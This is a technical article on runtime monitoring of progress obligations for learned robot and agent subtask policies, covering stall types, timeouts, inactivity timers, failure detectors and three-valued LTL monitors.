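# Runtime monitoring of progress and liveness obligations for learned subtask policies

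## Subtasks, obligations and why a stall has no moment of violation

Runtime monitoring means watching a system while it works and raising an alarm when its behaviour departs from a stated requirement. The familiar requirements are prohibitions, such as that a robot arm must not strike a person or that two trains must not be on the same stretch of track at the same time. Other requirements are obligations, such as that a lift must eventually arrive or that a robot sent to open a door must eventually open it. Obligations are harder to monitor because a machine that never finishes its task may do nothing wrong at any particular moment.

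The problem is most pressing for learned controllers. A *policy* is a rule that maps what a robot observes to its next action. A learned policy is usually a neural network, and nobody can tell by inspecting the network where it will get stuck. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) explains that engineers are also wary of giving one such policy a long task, because small prediction errors compound over many steps. A common remedy is to split the task into *subtasks* and train a separate policy for each.

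Suppose a delivery robot has to bring a parcel into a room behind a closed door. One subtask policy drives the robot to the door, a second opens the door, and a third carries the parcel through. The active policy chooses one action per second.

For the three to fit together, each needs a *subtask contract*. Neary, Samyal and colleagues (2023), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality*, describe a subtask by the states in which its policy may start (the entry conditions), the states it has to reach (the exit conditions), a time horizon $T$ and a minimum probability of success $p$. The policy meets the contract if, for every entry state $s$,

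$$\Pr(\text{exit condition holds within } T \text{ steps} \mid \text{start in } s) \ \ge\ p.$$

For the door policy, the entry states might be those with the robot at arm's length from the closed door, and the exit states those with the door wide open, with $T = 30$ seconds and $p = 0.95$. Neary and colleagues included the horizon $T$ so that the whole chain would end in finite time. *Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) keeps both numbers for teams of unlike robots, as a timeout and a required success probability for each subtask. A contract often contains prohibitions too, such as a rule that the robot must not hit the door frame. The *progress obligation* is the part of the contract that requires a result.

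The probability $p$ describes the policy over many attempts, so no single attempt can violate the contract. With $p$ at 0.95, a policy that fails to open a door once in twenty tries still meets it. A *monitor*, by contrast, reads one execution as it happens and issues a verdict or an alarm about it. After an alarm, a *fallback* takes over: a retry, another policy, a new plan, a stop or a person.

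Even success can be hard to detect. Neary and colleagues assume that some mechanism ends the subtask as soon as the exit condition holds, and they note that a robot with only a partial view of its surroundings may need an external trigger for this. The delivery robot has a reliable sensor on the door hinge, so it avoids this problem.

### Bad prefixes and open futures

Two clauses of the door policy's contract require the robot never to hit the door frame and to eventually open the door. If the gripper strikes the frame at second 14, the log up to that second is enough to prove a violation, and nothing the robot does afterwards can undo it. But if the door is still closed at second 14, or even at second 400, the log contains no violation of the second clause, because the door could still open at second 401.

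Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, turned this contrast into formal definitions. They model an execution as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma = s_0 s_1 s_2 \ldots$, in which the last state repeats forever if the program stops. A property is the set of executions that satisfy it. Write $\sigma_i$ for the first $i$ states of $\sigma$. Then $P$ is a *safety property* if

$$\forall \sigma:\ \ \sigma \notin P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

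where $\beta$ ranges over all infinite continuations. Every violating execution, in other words, has a finite beginning that already excludes recovery. That beginning is a *bad prefix*. And $P$ is a *liveness property* if

$$\forall \alpha\ \exists \beta:\ \ \alpha\beta \in P,$$

where $\alpha$ is any finite sequence of states. However discouraging the beginning, some continuation satisfies the property. Boker, Henzinger and colleagues (2023), in *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata*, compress the difference into a phrase: a finite prefix can falsify a property "always for safety, never for liveness".

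The continuations in these definitions include ones that no real robot would produce. For example, the definitions still allow the door to open after the gripper motor has burnt out. A monitor with a model of the system can rule out some of these continuations. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, treats classical monitoring as the special case in which the model permits every event at every step, and gives examples in which a narrower model lets an observer reach a final verdict from a finite log. If engineers knew for certain that a burnt-out motor never restarts and that nobody else will open the door, the log entry for the burnout would be enough for a final verdict. Learned policies seldom come with such a model, and nobody knows in advance whether the network will find the handle on its ninth attempt.

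Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The safety part is the smallest safety property that contains the original one. For "eventually open the door", that smallest property is the set of all executions, so a monitor that looks only for bad prefixes has nothing to check.

### Once, again and again, or by a deadline

Temporal logic is a compact notation for such requirements, and many of them need only three operators. $F\varphi$, "eventually $\varphi$", means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later step. $G\varphi$, "always $\varphi$", means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later step. $\varphi\,U\,\psi$, "$\varphi$ until $\psi$", means that $\psi$ holds now or at some later step and that $\varphi$ holds at every step before then. $\neg$ means "not", and the arrow means "if … then".

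| Requirement | Formula | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Never hit the frame | $G\,\neg\text{hit}$ | safety |
| Open the door (one-off) | $F\,\text{open}$ | liveness |
| Deliver every parcel loaded (recurring) | $G(\text{loaded} \rightarrow F\,\text{delivered})$ | liveness |
| Open the door within 30 seconds (deadline) | $F^{\le 30}\,\text{open}$ | safety |
| Keep off the frame until the door is open | $\neg\text{hit}\ U\ \text{open}$ | a safety part and a liveness part |

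A finite log can confirm a one-off obligation, because the obligation is over once the good event has happened, but it can never refute one. A finite log can't even confirm a recurring obligation. Alpern and Schneider's example is starvation freedom, which requires a process to make progress infinitely often ($G\,F\,\text{progress}$). The "good thing" in this case is an endless series of events, so no finite log can confirm or refute it.

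The deadline in the table, "open within 30 seconds", is a safety property, although it reads like a duty. Bollig defines $F^{\le D}\varphi$ as a finite list of alternatives: $\varphi$ holds now, or at the next step, and so on up to $D$ steps ahead. With one step per second and $D = 30$, the list covers 31 states, $s_0$ to $s_{30}$. If the door is closed in all 31, those states form a bad prefix, because no continuation can satisfy the property. Henzinger (1992) observed more generally, in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later*, that a response that must come eventually is a classical liveness property, while a response that must come within a fixed time has many characteristics of safety, because time keeps advancing.

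A deadline thus supplies a moment of violation, but it comes late. Suppose the gripper slips off the handle at second 12 and the robot scrapes at the door from then on. For the next 18 seconds the attempt makes no progress, yet the log contains no violation. Even at second 29, with the robot facing the opposite wall, the door could formally be open in the next state. Such a stretch is a *stall*, in which the policy is no longer on course to meet its progress obligation. A stall depends on where the execution is heading, so no single log entry can show it.

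### Four ways to stall

Much of the recent evidence on what stalls look like comes from vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements.

The simplest stall is standing still. *Spa-Bench* (Tien-Smith, Pidden and Potamias, 2026) tested such models on a real tabletop arm. On a counting task ("leave exactly two objects in the bowl") in combinations withheld from training, three policies failed all 150 trials, and in 148 of them the arm took no action. A motion detector isn't enough to identify a stall, because standing still is sometimes correct. The benchmark also has scenes in which the requested arrangement already holds and the robot should do nothing. In a placement task, the policies succeeded in 75 to 95% of those scenes but in only 5 to 15% of matched scenes that needed a correction. They mostly stayed still in both. Similarly,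 a delivery robot that pauses to let someone out of a room is working correctly.

A robot in a loop keeps acting, for example by pulling a handle, slipping, and pulling again. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, define a repetition loop as repeated, oscillatory or redundant action without meaningful progress. They ran four policies on four tasks with a low-cost arm, and 181 of 320 trials failed. Their per-task counts add up to 171 failures with loops, and the share was above 90% for every policy. They recorded unstable grasps in just as many failures, so the figure shows how often loops accompany failure but is weak evidence of how often they cause it. Loops are also common beyond robot arms. *VisGym* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that work from images and text, found them in more than 60% of traces, which a language model labelled.

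Drift is harder to see because each movement looks reasonable and is only slightly off. The errors add up until the gripper closes beside the handle. Yu and Qiu attribute the accumulated error on their arm to motor noise, play in the joints, control delay and imperfect calibration between camera and motion. The policy can also be at fault. Agia notes that a policy that produces constant outputs may leave the robot stuck in place or send it astray, so the same defect can look like stillness in one attempt and drift in the next.

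The last kind is confidently doing the wrong task. *Experiences from Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2025) describes a policy that ran its dish-cleaning routine when told to "put sponge in pot". When Tien-Smith and colleagues asked for an object by its position in a row, 74 of 79 failures came from picking the wrong object. On 120 matched scenes drawn from all six tasks, success rose from 42–61% to 82–89% once the instruction named the target outright, so motor skill was not the main obstacle in their benchmark.

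When a policy chains subtasks, it can execute the wrong one or switch at the wrong time. In *APT* (2026), one policy failed all 20 of its chained trials, 12 of them through errors like these. In a related failure, which Yu and Qiu call state mismatch, the policy continues as if an earlier failed step had worked. The delivery robot's third policy, for example, might drive smoothly through the doorway with the parcel lying on the floor behind it, and the log would show purposeful movement throughout.

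A detector tuned to one of these patterns tends to miss the others. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) concludes that no single signal proves task failure.

### Late alarms and false ones

*Detection delay* is the time from the start of a stall to the alarm. If the gripper slips for good at second 12 and the alarm comes at second 27, the delay is 15 seconds. Published figures often measure something else. Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Progress Probes $P^2$*, give each moment of an attempt a score $s(\tau_t)$, computed from everything observed up to time $t$, and define the detection time as the first moment at which the score exceeds a threshold $\delta$:

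$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

This clock starts with the attempt, so the same alarm has a detection time of 27. Converting between the two numbers requires someone to mark when the stall began. Bhardwaj and colleagues labelled the moment of failure by hand in each of their 300 failed simulated runs. That moment is easy enough to mark for a slipped gripper, but the choice is somewhat arbitrary for drift.

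A *false alarm* is an alarm on an execution that would have met its obligation if left alone. Bhardwaj and colleagues express the rate as $P(T_\delta \le H \mid Y = 1)$, the probability of an alarm within the maximum length $H$ of an attempt, given that the attempt succeeds within $H$. The choice of $H$ affects which attempts count as successes. Tien-Smith and colleagues cut trials off after 60 seconds but allowed 90 for one model with slower inference, so a run that would finish the task at 70 seconds fails under the first limit but succeeds under the second.

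The "if left alone" part of the definition is hard to check, because once the fallback has taken over, nobody learns how the original attempt would have ended. *Physical AI* points out that an alarm is not false just because the intervention after it prevented a failure. A successful fallback doesn't prove the alarm right either, since the first policy might also have succeeded. The clean way to count false alarms is to log every alarm without acting on it and let each attempt run to its end.

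A monitor that reports contact with the door frame hardly faces this problem. When it fires, the bad prefix is complete, so the alarm is correct unless the sensor is faulty. Some safety monitors predict contact and brake before it happens, and they can brake for a collision that would not have occurred. Progress monitors, however, normally rely on prediction, because any alarm before the deadline predicts the failure of an attempt that has so far broken no rule.

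A false alarm can cause the failure the monitor was meant to catch. Suppose the handle is stiff and the door policy is slow but healthy, so the door would open at second 28, just before the deadline. An alarm at second 25 sends the robot back to start again, the retry takes 20 seconds, and the door opens at second 45, after the deadline. If the alarm instead stops the robot permanently, Alpern and Schneider's convention treats the final state, with the door closed, as repeating forever. The stop therefore violates "eventually open the door", which no finite log could violate.

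How long a monitor should wait before raising an alarm depends on the policy. In Yu and Qiu's trials, one model recovered unaided from 8 of 26 intermediate failures and another from 1 of 31. Stopping the policy at the first failure would have prevented recovery in nearly a third of the first model's cases but in only one of the second's. Agia argues that erratic behaviour needs a fast alarm because it can end in a collision, whereas a failure to progress does not require immediate intervention. A monitor can therefore wait before flagging a stall, although waiting delays detection when the stall is real.

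## Timeouts and inactivity timers

The simplest progress monitor checks a deadline. An engineer replaces "eventually open the door" with "open the door within $T$ seconds", and the monitor starts a clock when the subtask begins. It needs only this clock and a sensor on the door's hinge, not a model of the door or access to the neural network. If the door is still closed after $T$ seconds, the monitor raises an alarm, whether the robot is standing still, looping, drifting or working at the wrong door. For a recurring obligation, such as delivering every parcel loaded, the monitor starts a separate clock each time a parcel is loaded.

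Adding a deadline makes the requirement stricter. Opening the door at second 31 satisfies "eventually open the door" but violates "open it within 30 seconds", so an alarm at second 30 can correctly report a missed deadline even though the robot would still have met the original obligation. Sometimes the deadline is a real requirement, as when the robot has to catch a lift that leaves after 30 seconds. Often, however, the engineer picked 30 because most test runs took less, and then the deadline is only a guess about how long healthy attempts last. A larger $T$ makes the monitor less likely to flag a healthy attempt, but no $T$ rules this out unless healthy attempts have a maximum duration.

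### What an unfinished attempt is evidence of

Suppose a healthy attempt opens the door in any given second with probability 0.1, whatever has happened before. Such attempts take 10 seconds on average. Suppose also that 5% of all attempts are stuck from the start and never succeed. The share of healthy attempts still unfinished after $T$ seconds is $0.9^T$, which is 5.2% at 28 seconds and 1.0% at 44 seconds. A timeout at $T$ aborts these healthy attempts, so $0.9^T$ is its false-alarm rate.

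An operator who receives the alarm needs a different number, the probability that this particular attempt is stuck. Bayes' rule gives it. If $s$ is the share of attempts that are stuck,

$$\Pr(\text{stuck} \mid \text{unfinished at } T) \;=\; \frac{s}{s + (1-s)\,0.9^{T}}.$$

With $s = 0.05$ and $T = 28$, this probability is $0.05 / (0.05 + 0.0497)$, or about 50%. The timeout aborts about one healthy attempt in 19, yet about half of its alarms are false because healthy attempts outnumber stuck ones by 19 to 1. With a 44-second timeout, the probability rises to 84%.

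The answer depends heavily on $s$:

| Share of attempts stuck | Unfinished at 10 s | Unfinished at 28 s | Unfinished at 44 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 16% | 51% |
| 5% | 13% | 50% | 84% |
| 20% | 42% | 83% | 96% |

Each second of waiting multiplies the odds that the attempt is stuck by $1/0.9$, so the odds double about every 6.6 seconds. The odds become even after 13 seconds if a fifth of attempts get stuck, but only after 44 seconds if one in a hundred does. Healthy attempts behave identically in all three rows. If an engineer tunes the timeout in a laboratory with awkward doors, where $s$ is 20%, and then sends the robot to a building where $s$ is 1%, most alarms at 28 seconds will be false. In the reverse case, a larger share of alarms will be correct, but the robot will wait longer than it needs to.

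With the same numbers, the policy succeeds within 30 seconds with probability $0.95 \times (1 - 0.9^{30})$, or 91%, which is below the 95% its contract requires. Extending the horizon to 44 seconds raises this to 94%, but no finite horizon reaches 95%, because one attempt in twenty never ends. The engineer would have to lower the required probability $p$ or reduce the number of stuck attempts.

Detection delay is longest for attempts that are stuck from the start, which run for the full 28 seconds before the timeout raises an alarm. The acceptable delay depends on how harmful late detection is compared with a false alarm.

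### When a retry saves time

The usual fallback after a timeout is a retry. Whether a retry saves time depends on the *completion rate*, the probability that an unfinished attempt finishes in the next second. For healthy attempts at the door, this rate is always 0.1, which makes them *memoryless*. After 28 seconds without success, the expected remaining wait is still 10 seconds, the same as for a fresh attempt. Restarting a memoryless attempt therefore saves no time, and it loses time if the robot first has to back away and line up again. If that reset takes 10 seconds and no attempts get stuck, a 28-second timeout raises the average time to open the door from 10 to about 10.6 seconds.

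Because some attempts are stuck, the completion rate across all attempts falls from 0.095 at the start to 0.05 by second 28 and 0.016 by second 44. No individual attempt slows down, but the longer an attempt has lasted, the more likely it is to be stuck. Without a timeout, stuck attempts make the average time infinite.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993), in *Optimal Speedup of Las Vegas Algorithms*, analysed this choice for computer programs that always return a correct answer but take a random time to do so. Let $X$ be the duration of one attempt, $Q(T)$ the probability that it finishes within $T$, and $c$ the time that a reset takes. Then

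$$\text{average total time} \;=\; \frac{E[\min(X,T)] \;+\; c\,\bigl(1-Q(T)\bigr)}{Q(T)}.$$

The numerator is the average time spent on one attempt, including the reset if the attempt fails, and dividing by $Q(T)$ accounts for the repetitions. In the original analysis $c$ is zero because the programs restart instantly. For the door policy with $c = 10$, a 10-second timeout gives an average of 17.0 seconds. The best timeout is 31 seconds, with an average of 12.6, and a timeout of 120 seconds gives 16.8. Every timeout from 28 to 44 seconds gives an average within half a second of the minimum, so the exact choice in that range matters little. If resets took no time, the best timeout would be one second, because the completion rate is highest at the start.

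Restarts help most when running times have a *heavy tail*, meaning that a small share of runs takes far longer than a typical one. Suppose 90% of attempts take 10 seconds and the rest take 1,000. Without restarts, the average is 109 seconds. Restarting any attempt that hasn't finished after 10 seconds lowers the average to 11.1 seconds, or 12.2 if each reset takes 10 seconds.

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that when the distribution of running times is known, repeating one well-chosen cutoff gives the lowest possible average total time. They also found a strategy for when the distribution is unknown, which uses runs of length 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, where each completed pair of equal runs leads to a run twice as long. Its average total time is within a logarithmic factor of the optimum, and no other strategy that works without knowing the distribution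 can guarantee more than a constant-factor improvement.

For some subtasks, a restart is harmful. If carrying a parcel across a hall takes at least 25 seconds, the completion rate is zero until then and rises afterwards. A 20-second timeout would discard 20 seconds of useful work on each attempt, and the policy would never complete the subtask. In general, a restart helps only if the expected remaining time of the current attempt exceeds the reset time plus the expected time of a fresh attempt.

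All of this assumes that attempts are independent, which is easy to arrange for a program that uses random numbers but much less certain for a robot. A policy that maps the same camera image to the same movement may well repeat its mistake, and if the door is locked, no retry will open it. Suppose two attempts in a row time out at 28 seconds. If each attempt gets stuck by chance, independently of the other, the probability that the second is stuck is again 50%. If the door is the cause, the evidence accumulates over 56 seconds, and the probability is 95%. Another retry is reasonable in the first case, but in the second the robot should probably call a person.

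### Timers that movement resets

A fixed deadline works better for opening a door than for crossing a building, because the time a robot needs to cross a building depends on the route and on people standing in the corridor. An *inactivity timer* instead measures the time since the last sign of progress and lets the attempt continue as long as these signs keep appearing.

Nav2, an open-source software package for steering mobile robots, includes an inactivity timer, implemented in the few dozen lines of *simple_progress_checker.cpp*. The checker stores a baseline position and the current time. Once the robot's straight-line distance from the baseline exceeds 0.5 metres, the checker stores the new position as the baseline and restarts the clock. If more than 10 seconds pass without such a move, the check fails. Both numbers are defaults that the user can change.

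An inactivity timer works well when a robot stops completely. At a cruising speed of 0.5 metres per second, the timer restarts about once a second, so it raises the alarm 9 to 10 seconds after the robot stops, however long the journey has lasted.

The defaults also imply a minimum speed of 5 centimetres per second. A healthy robot moving at 4 centimetres per second covers only 40 centimetres in 10 seconds and triggers a false alarm. *Configuring the progress checker in Navigation2* (ninamwa, 2020) reports this problem. With the speed set too low, navigation failed because the controller "fails to make progress". The documentation quoted there advises a longer time allowance for slow robots. The checker would do worse on the door policy, because the robot's base stands still while the arm works. It would act as a plain 10-second timeout and abort 35% of healthy attempts.

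The checker's more serious weakness is that it can miss loops. According to Nav2's reference page, it is meant to make sure that the robot is "actually progressing towards a goal", but its only input is the robot's current position. A robot that shuttles forever between two points 2 metres apart, at 0.5 metres per second, keeps moving more than 0.5 metres from the last baseline and never triggers the alarm.

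In the forum post *[Nav2] Feedback Required*, a Nav2 maintainer described a recurring fault on real robots when two corridors lead to the goal at almost the same cost. The robot sets off down one, recomputes its route, stops, turns round to take the other, and then recomputes again. Another user described a robot that leaves a blocked corridor, loses sight of the obstacle and plans a route straight back into the same corridor. If each leg of such a loop carries the robot beyond the 0.5-metre radius within the time limit, the progress checker does not report a failure. The maintainers proposed preventing the loop, rather than detecting it, by recomputing the route only every 15 seconds, later shortened to 10, unless the current path became invalid.

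Counting more kinds of activity as progress reduces false alarms but lets more loops go undetected. Nav2's *PoseProgressChecker* also counts a rotation of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) within the same 10 seconds as progress. This helps a robot that must turn on the spot before driving off, but a robot spinning endlessly at 3 degrees per second also passes the check.

A stricter timer could restart only when the robot comes closer to the goal than it has ever been. It would catch the shuttling robot, but it would also raise false alarms on detours, where a healthy robot must drive away from the goal for a while. Nav2's *AdaptiveToleranceGoalChecker* does test whether the robot has stopped getting closer to the goal, but it uses the test to decide that a robot already near the goal has arrived.

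Temporal logic makes the weakness precise. With $\lor$ for "or" and $D$ for the time allowance, an inactivity timer on the door subtask checks

$$G\,F^{\le D}(\text{sign} \lor \text{open}),$$

which requires that at every moment a sign of progress, or an open door, is at most $D$ seconds away. A robot that loops for ever can satisfy this formula without opening the door. A robot that hesitates for 12 seconds and then opens it violates the formula if $D$ is 10. Neither requirement implies the other. A deadline is too strict, but an attempt that meets it has at least met the original obligation as well. An attempt that keeps an inactivity timer quiet may never do so.

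### Counting stalled rounds

Agents built on language models have no physical position to measure. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a team of such agents that browse the web, read files, and write and run code. A lead agent, the Orchestrator, plans the work and assigns the steps. In each round, it checks whether the request is complete, whether the team is repeating itself, and whether it is making progress, and decides which agent should act next and what that agent should do.

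If the answers indicate a loop or a lack of progress, a stall counter increases by one. In the experiments, the agents continued while the counter was two or less. Once it exceeds two, the Orchestrator reflects on what may have gone wrong and revises the plan, and all agents clear their working context before restarting. Fourney and colleagues present the counter as a limited budget for recovering from small errors, much as a time allowance lets a robot hesitate.

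Unlike Nav2's checker, this design looks for loops explicitly, but its alarm is only as reliable as the Orchestrator's judgement. An agent searching for a document that doesn't exist can reword its query and open new pages every round. A model reading the transcript may well count each round as progress, in which case the counter never moves.

A loop can also go undetected by a counter when the judgement is mostly right. Microsoft has since built the method into its Agent Framework, a toolkit for assembling teams of agents, whose documentation describes the limit as one on *consecutive* stalls. With a limit of three, a cycle of two unproductive rounds followed by one that looks productive can continue indefinitely. Replanning can also loop if each new plan leads back to the same dead end. The sample configuration in Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) allows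 3 stalls, and it also sets limits of 10 rounds in total and 2 resets of the plan, which no judgement about progress can extend.

Cloudflare's *Durable recovery* separates the two kinds of limit even more clearly. It covers AI agent turns that the platform tries to resume after an interruption. Recovery stops after a set time without forward progress, 5 minutes by default, and the timer restarts with each attempt that makes progress. A second setting guards against runaway loops by capping total content and tool use, even for a turn that still seems to be progressing. This cap is infinite by default, so a loop that keeps producing output can continue unless a developer sets a cap or adds a stopping rule.

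An inactivity timer limits the time between signs of progress but not the number of signs, so it doesn't bound the whole attempt. To do that, the engineer needs either a sign that can occur only a limited number of times or an overall cap. An overall cap is a deadline counted in rounds or units of work instead of seconds, and it brings back false alarms on long but healthy attempts.

### Failure detectors and timeouts that adapt

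Distributed systems pose a similar problem when one computer must tell whether another has crashed. If messages can take arbitrarily long, a crashed process looks the same from outside as one that is "very slow". In *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, Chandra and Toueg (1996) therefore allow the detector to make mistakes. Their *failure detector* keeps a list of suspected processes and can later remove a process from it. They judge the detector by *completeness*, which requires it to eventually suspect every crashed process, and *accuracy*, which restricts its false suspicions of working processes.

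One of their detectors uses a timeout that grows. Every process regularly sends an "I am alive" message, known as a *heartbeat*. If none arrives from process $q$ within the current timeout, the detector suspects $q$. If a heartbeat from $q$ arrives later, the detector withdraws the suspicion and lengthens the timeout for $q$ by one unit.

Chandra and Toueg proved that this detector eventually stops making mistakes if message delays and relative process speeds have some upper bound from some time onwards, even if the bound and the time are unknown. Each mistake about a healthy process lengthens the timeout. If the mistakes continued forever, the timeout would eventually exceed any bound, and every later heartbeat from that process would arrive in time, so the mistakes must stop.

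The door policy has no such bound, since every finite timeout $T$ leaves a fraction $0.9^T$ of healthy attempts unfinished. Lengthening the timeout by one second after every mistake would make mistakes rarer but never eliminate them. The rate would fall from one in 103 healthy attempts at 44 seconds to one in 556 at 60 seconds, while every stuck attempt would take longer to detect.

Increasing a timeout after false alarms also requires a way to detect them. Chandra and Toueg's detector can do so because a wrongly suspected process keeps running and its late heartbeat still arrives. A monitor whose alarm aborts the attempt gets no such correction. Isis, an earlier toolkit for distributed programs, similarly forced wrongly suspected processes out of the group as if they had crashed, which made the detector look perfect to the application. Chandra and Toueg point out that such a system must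 set its timeouts very conservatively, close to the worst case. In the version of Isis current at the time, the timeout was over 10 seconds. They argue that the timeout can be much closer to the average case where a suspicion only delays the application. Similarly, a robot monitor can raise an alarm early if the alarm only prompts the planner to prepare an alternative while the policy keeps trying, but it should wait longer if the alarm stops the arm.

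Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The ϕ Accrual Failure Detector*, took this further and replaced the yes-or-no suspicion with a number. Their detector records the recent intervals between heartbeats, fits a normal distribution to them, and computes

$$\varphi \;=\; -\log_{10} P_{\text{later}}(t),$$

where $t$ is the time since the last heartbeat and $P_{\text{later}}(t)$ is the estimated probability that a heartbeat takes longer than that. At $\varphi = 1$ about 10% of heartbeats from a healthy process would still be on their way, and at $\varphi = 2$ about 1%. Different values can trigger different reactions. In their example, a master computer first stops sending new jobs to a silent worker, then gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and only at a high value removes it from the list. The idea is still in use, for instance in Apache Pekko's *PhiAccrualFailureDetector*,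 which computes the same formula and leaves the threshold to the user.

Applied to completion times, $\varphi$ reaches 1.28 for the door policy at 28 seconds and 2.01 at 44. A value of $\varphi = 2$ means that 1% of healthy attempts last this long, not that the attempt is 99% certain to be stuck. The probability that it is stuck also depends on the base rate of stuck attempts, which has to come from another source. If one attempt in a hundred is stuck, the probability is 51%, as the table above shows.

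The fitted distribution can also be wrong. Hayashibara and colleagues tested their detector for a week on a link from Switzerland to Japan, with about ten heartbeats per second and 5.8 million in total. Neither machine failed, so every suspicion was a mistake. The mistake rate dropped sharply as the threshold rose from 0.5 to 2, and again between 8 and 12, where single lost messages stopped raising suspicions. The link lost messages in 814 bursts, about one per 7,000 heartbeats, so the nominal rate for a threshold of 8, one mistake per hundred million heartbeats, was far too optimistic. The average detection time climbed steeply once the threshold passed 10 or 11.

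A robot has far less data. The detector in that experiment used the last 1,000 intervals, which took under two minutes to collect, whereas a door policy yields one completion time per successful attempt. The alarms also distort the sample. Suppose the monitor aborts attempts at 28 seconds and learns only from those that finished. Their average duration is 8.5 seconds, not 10. If the engineer fits the same kind of distribution to that average and again sets the timeout so that 5.2% of healthy attempts should exceed it, the new timeout is about 23 seconds. Repeating the procedure lowers it to about 21. To avoid this, the engineer has to count each aborted attempt as one that would have taken longer than the timeout, or have the monitor let some attempts continue after the alarm.

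Even a perfectly calibrated heartbeat detector would miss most stalls, because it tests only whether the software is running. A door-opening policy that is stuck still reads the camera and sends an action to the motors every second, so its heartbeats arrive on time. An engineer can replace the heartbeat with something closer to the task, such as an increase in the hinge angle, and keep the learned intervals and the graded reactions, but the detector loses its guarantee of completeness. Chandra and Toueg's proof relies on the fact that a crashed process eventually stops sending messages, whereas a stuck robot can repeatedly increase the hinge angle by pushing the door open a few centimetres, losing its grip, letting the door swing shut and pushing again until its battery runs out.

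## Three-valued temporal-logic monitors

A deadline or an inactivity timer replaces "eventually open the door" with a different requirement. A temporal-logic monitor keeps the requirement as the engineer wrote it and, after each step, reports true or false if the log is enough to decide. Often it isn't, so the monitor needs a third verdict.

Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2011), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, defined such verdicts for linear temporal logic (LTL), the standard logic built on operators such as $F$, $G$ and $U$. They call their three-valued version LTL3. For a finite log $u$ and a formula $\varphi$,

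$$[u \models \varphi] \;=\; \begin{cases} \text{true} & \text{if } u\sigma \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for every infinite continuation } \sigma,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } u\sigma \text{ satisfies } \varphi \text{ for no infinite continuation } \sigma,\\ ? & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The question mark means *inconclusive*. A log with the verdict false is a bad prefix, as before, and a log with the verdict true is a *good prefix*.

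A monitor with only two verdicts would have to judge a rule before its outcome is settled. Suppose the robot must keep off the frame until the door is open. While the door is closed and the frame untouched, the monitor would have to output either "true", as if the robot had already fulfilled the rule, or "false", as if it had already hit the frame. In *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), the same three researchers state two conditions that LTL3 meets. *Impartiality* means that the monitor gives no final verdict while some continuation could still contradict it, and *anticipation* means that it gives one as soon as all continuations lead to the same verdict.

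### Four formulas on one log

Suppose someone asks the robot to open the door at step 0. The robot needs four steps, the door then swings shut, the robot bumps into the frame, and a second request arrives at step 6. The monitor outputs these verdicts:

| Step | Event | $F\,\text{open}$ | $F^{\le 3}\,\text{open}$ | $\neg\text{hit}\ U\ \text{open}$ | $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{open})$ |
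|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | request, door closed | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 1 | door closed | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 2 | door closed | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| 3 | door closed | ? | false | ? | ? |
| 4 | door open | true | false | true | ? |
| 5 | door closed, robot hits frame | true | false | true | ? |
| 6 | request, door closed | true | false | true | ? |

The first formula can become true but never false. The second has a deadline, so it can become true or false, and here it becomes false at step 3. The third becomes true at step 4, and the collision at step 5 doesn't change that because the rule applied only until the door was open. If the robot had hit the frame at step 1 and opened the door at step 2, the third formula would have been false from step 1, while the first two would have become true at step 2.

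The fourth formula is a recurring obligation, which no finite log can confirm or refute, so its verdict is always inconclusive. Even if the robot burns out right after step 6, the verdict will remain "?" however long the monitor runs.

### Building the monitor

Bauer and colleagues reduce the problem of checking infinitely many continuations to a search in a finite graph, which a computer runs once, before the robot starts. For $\neg\text{hit}\ U\ \text{open}$, the construction is as follows.

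1. Write down the formula and its negation.
2. Translate each into a *Büchi automaton*, a finite graph that reads an execution state by state. It accepts an infinite execution if some path through the graph visits an accepting node infinitely often. The automaton for the formula stays in a node "waiting" while the door is closed and the frame untouched, and moves to an accepting node "done" when the door opens. If the robot hits the frame first, no edge fits and the automaton gets stuck. The automaton for the negation also starts in "waiting", moves to "broken" on an early collision and gets stuck when the door opens. Both of its nodes accept, because a door that never opens violates the formula too.
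3. For each node, check whether the automaton could accept any infinite execution from there. This *emptiness check* looks for a cycle that passes through an accepting node and that the automaton can still reach. It takes time proportional to the size of the graph.
4. Mark every node that passes the check as accepting, and let both automata read finite logs. The first now accepts a log exactly when some continuation satisfies the formula, and the second exactly when some continuation violates it.
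5. *Determinise* both automata. A Büchi automaton may offer several paths for the same log, so the computer replaces it with an automaton whose single current state records the set of nodes those paths could have reached.
6. Run the two side by side as one *product* automaton. If both accept the log, the verdict is inconclusive. If only the first accepts, no continuation violates the formula and the verdict is true. If only the second accepts, the verdict is false.
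7. *Minimise* the product by merging states that give the same verdicts on every possible future.

The monitor for this formula has three states, one for each verdict. The free software package *LTL3 Tools* (Bauer, 2018) builds such a monitor from a one-line command and draws it with green, red and yellow states.

For $G(\text{request} \rightarrow F\,\text{open})$, both automata can always accept some continuation, so every state of the product is labelled "?" and minimisation merges them all into one. The finished monitor therefore loses the product's distinction between logs with an unanswered request and logs without one.

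Steps 2 and 5 can each increase the size exponentially. A formula of length $n$ may therefore need a monitor with $2^{2^{O(n)}}$ states, and Bauer and colleagues cite a proof that some formulas need a doubly exponential number. A program can avoid the second increase by skipping step 5 and tracking the set of possible nodes during the run, but this takes more work at each step of the run.

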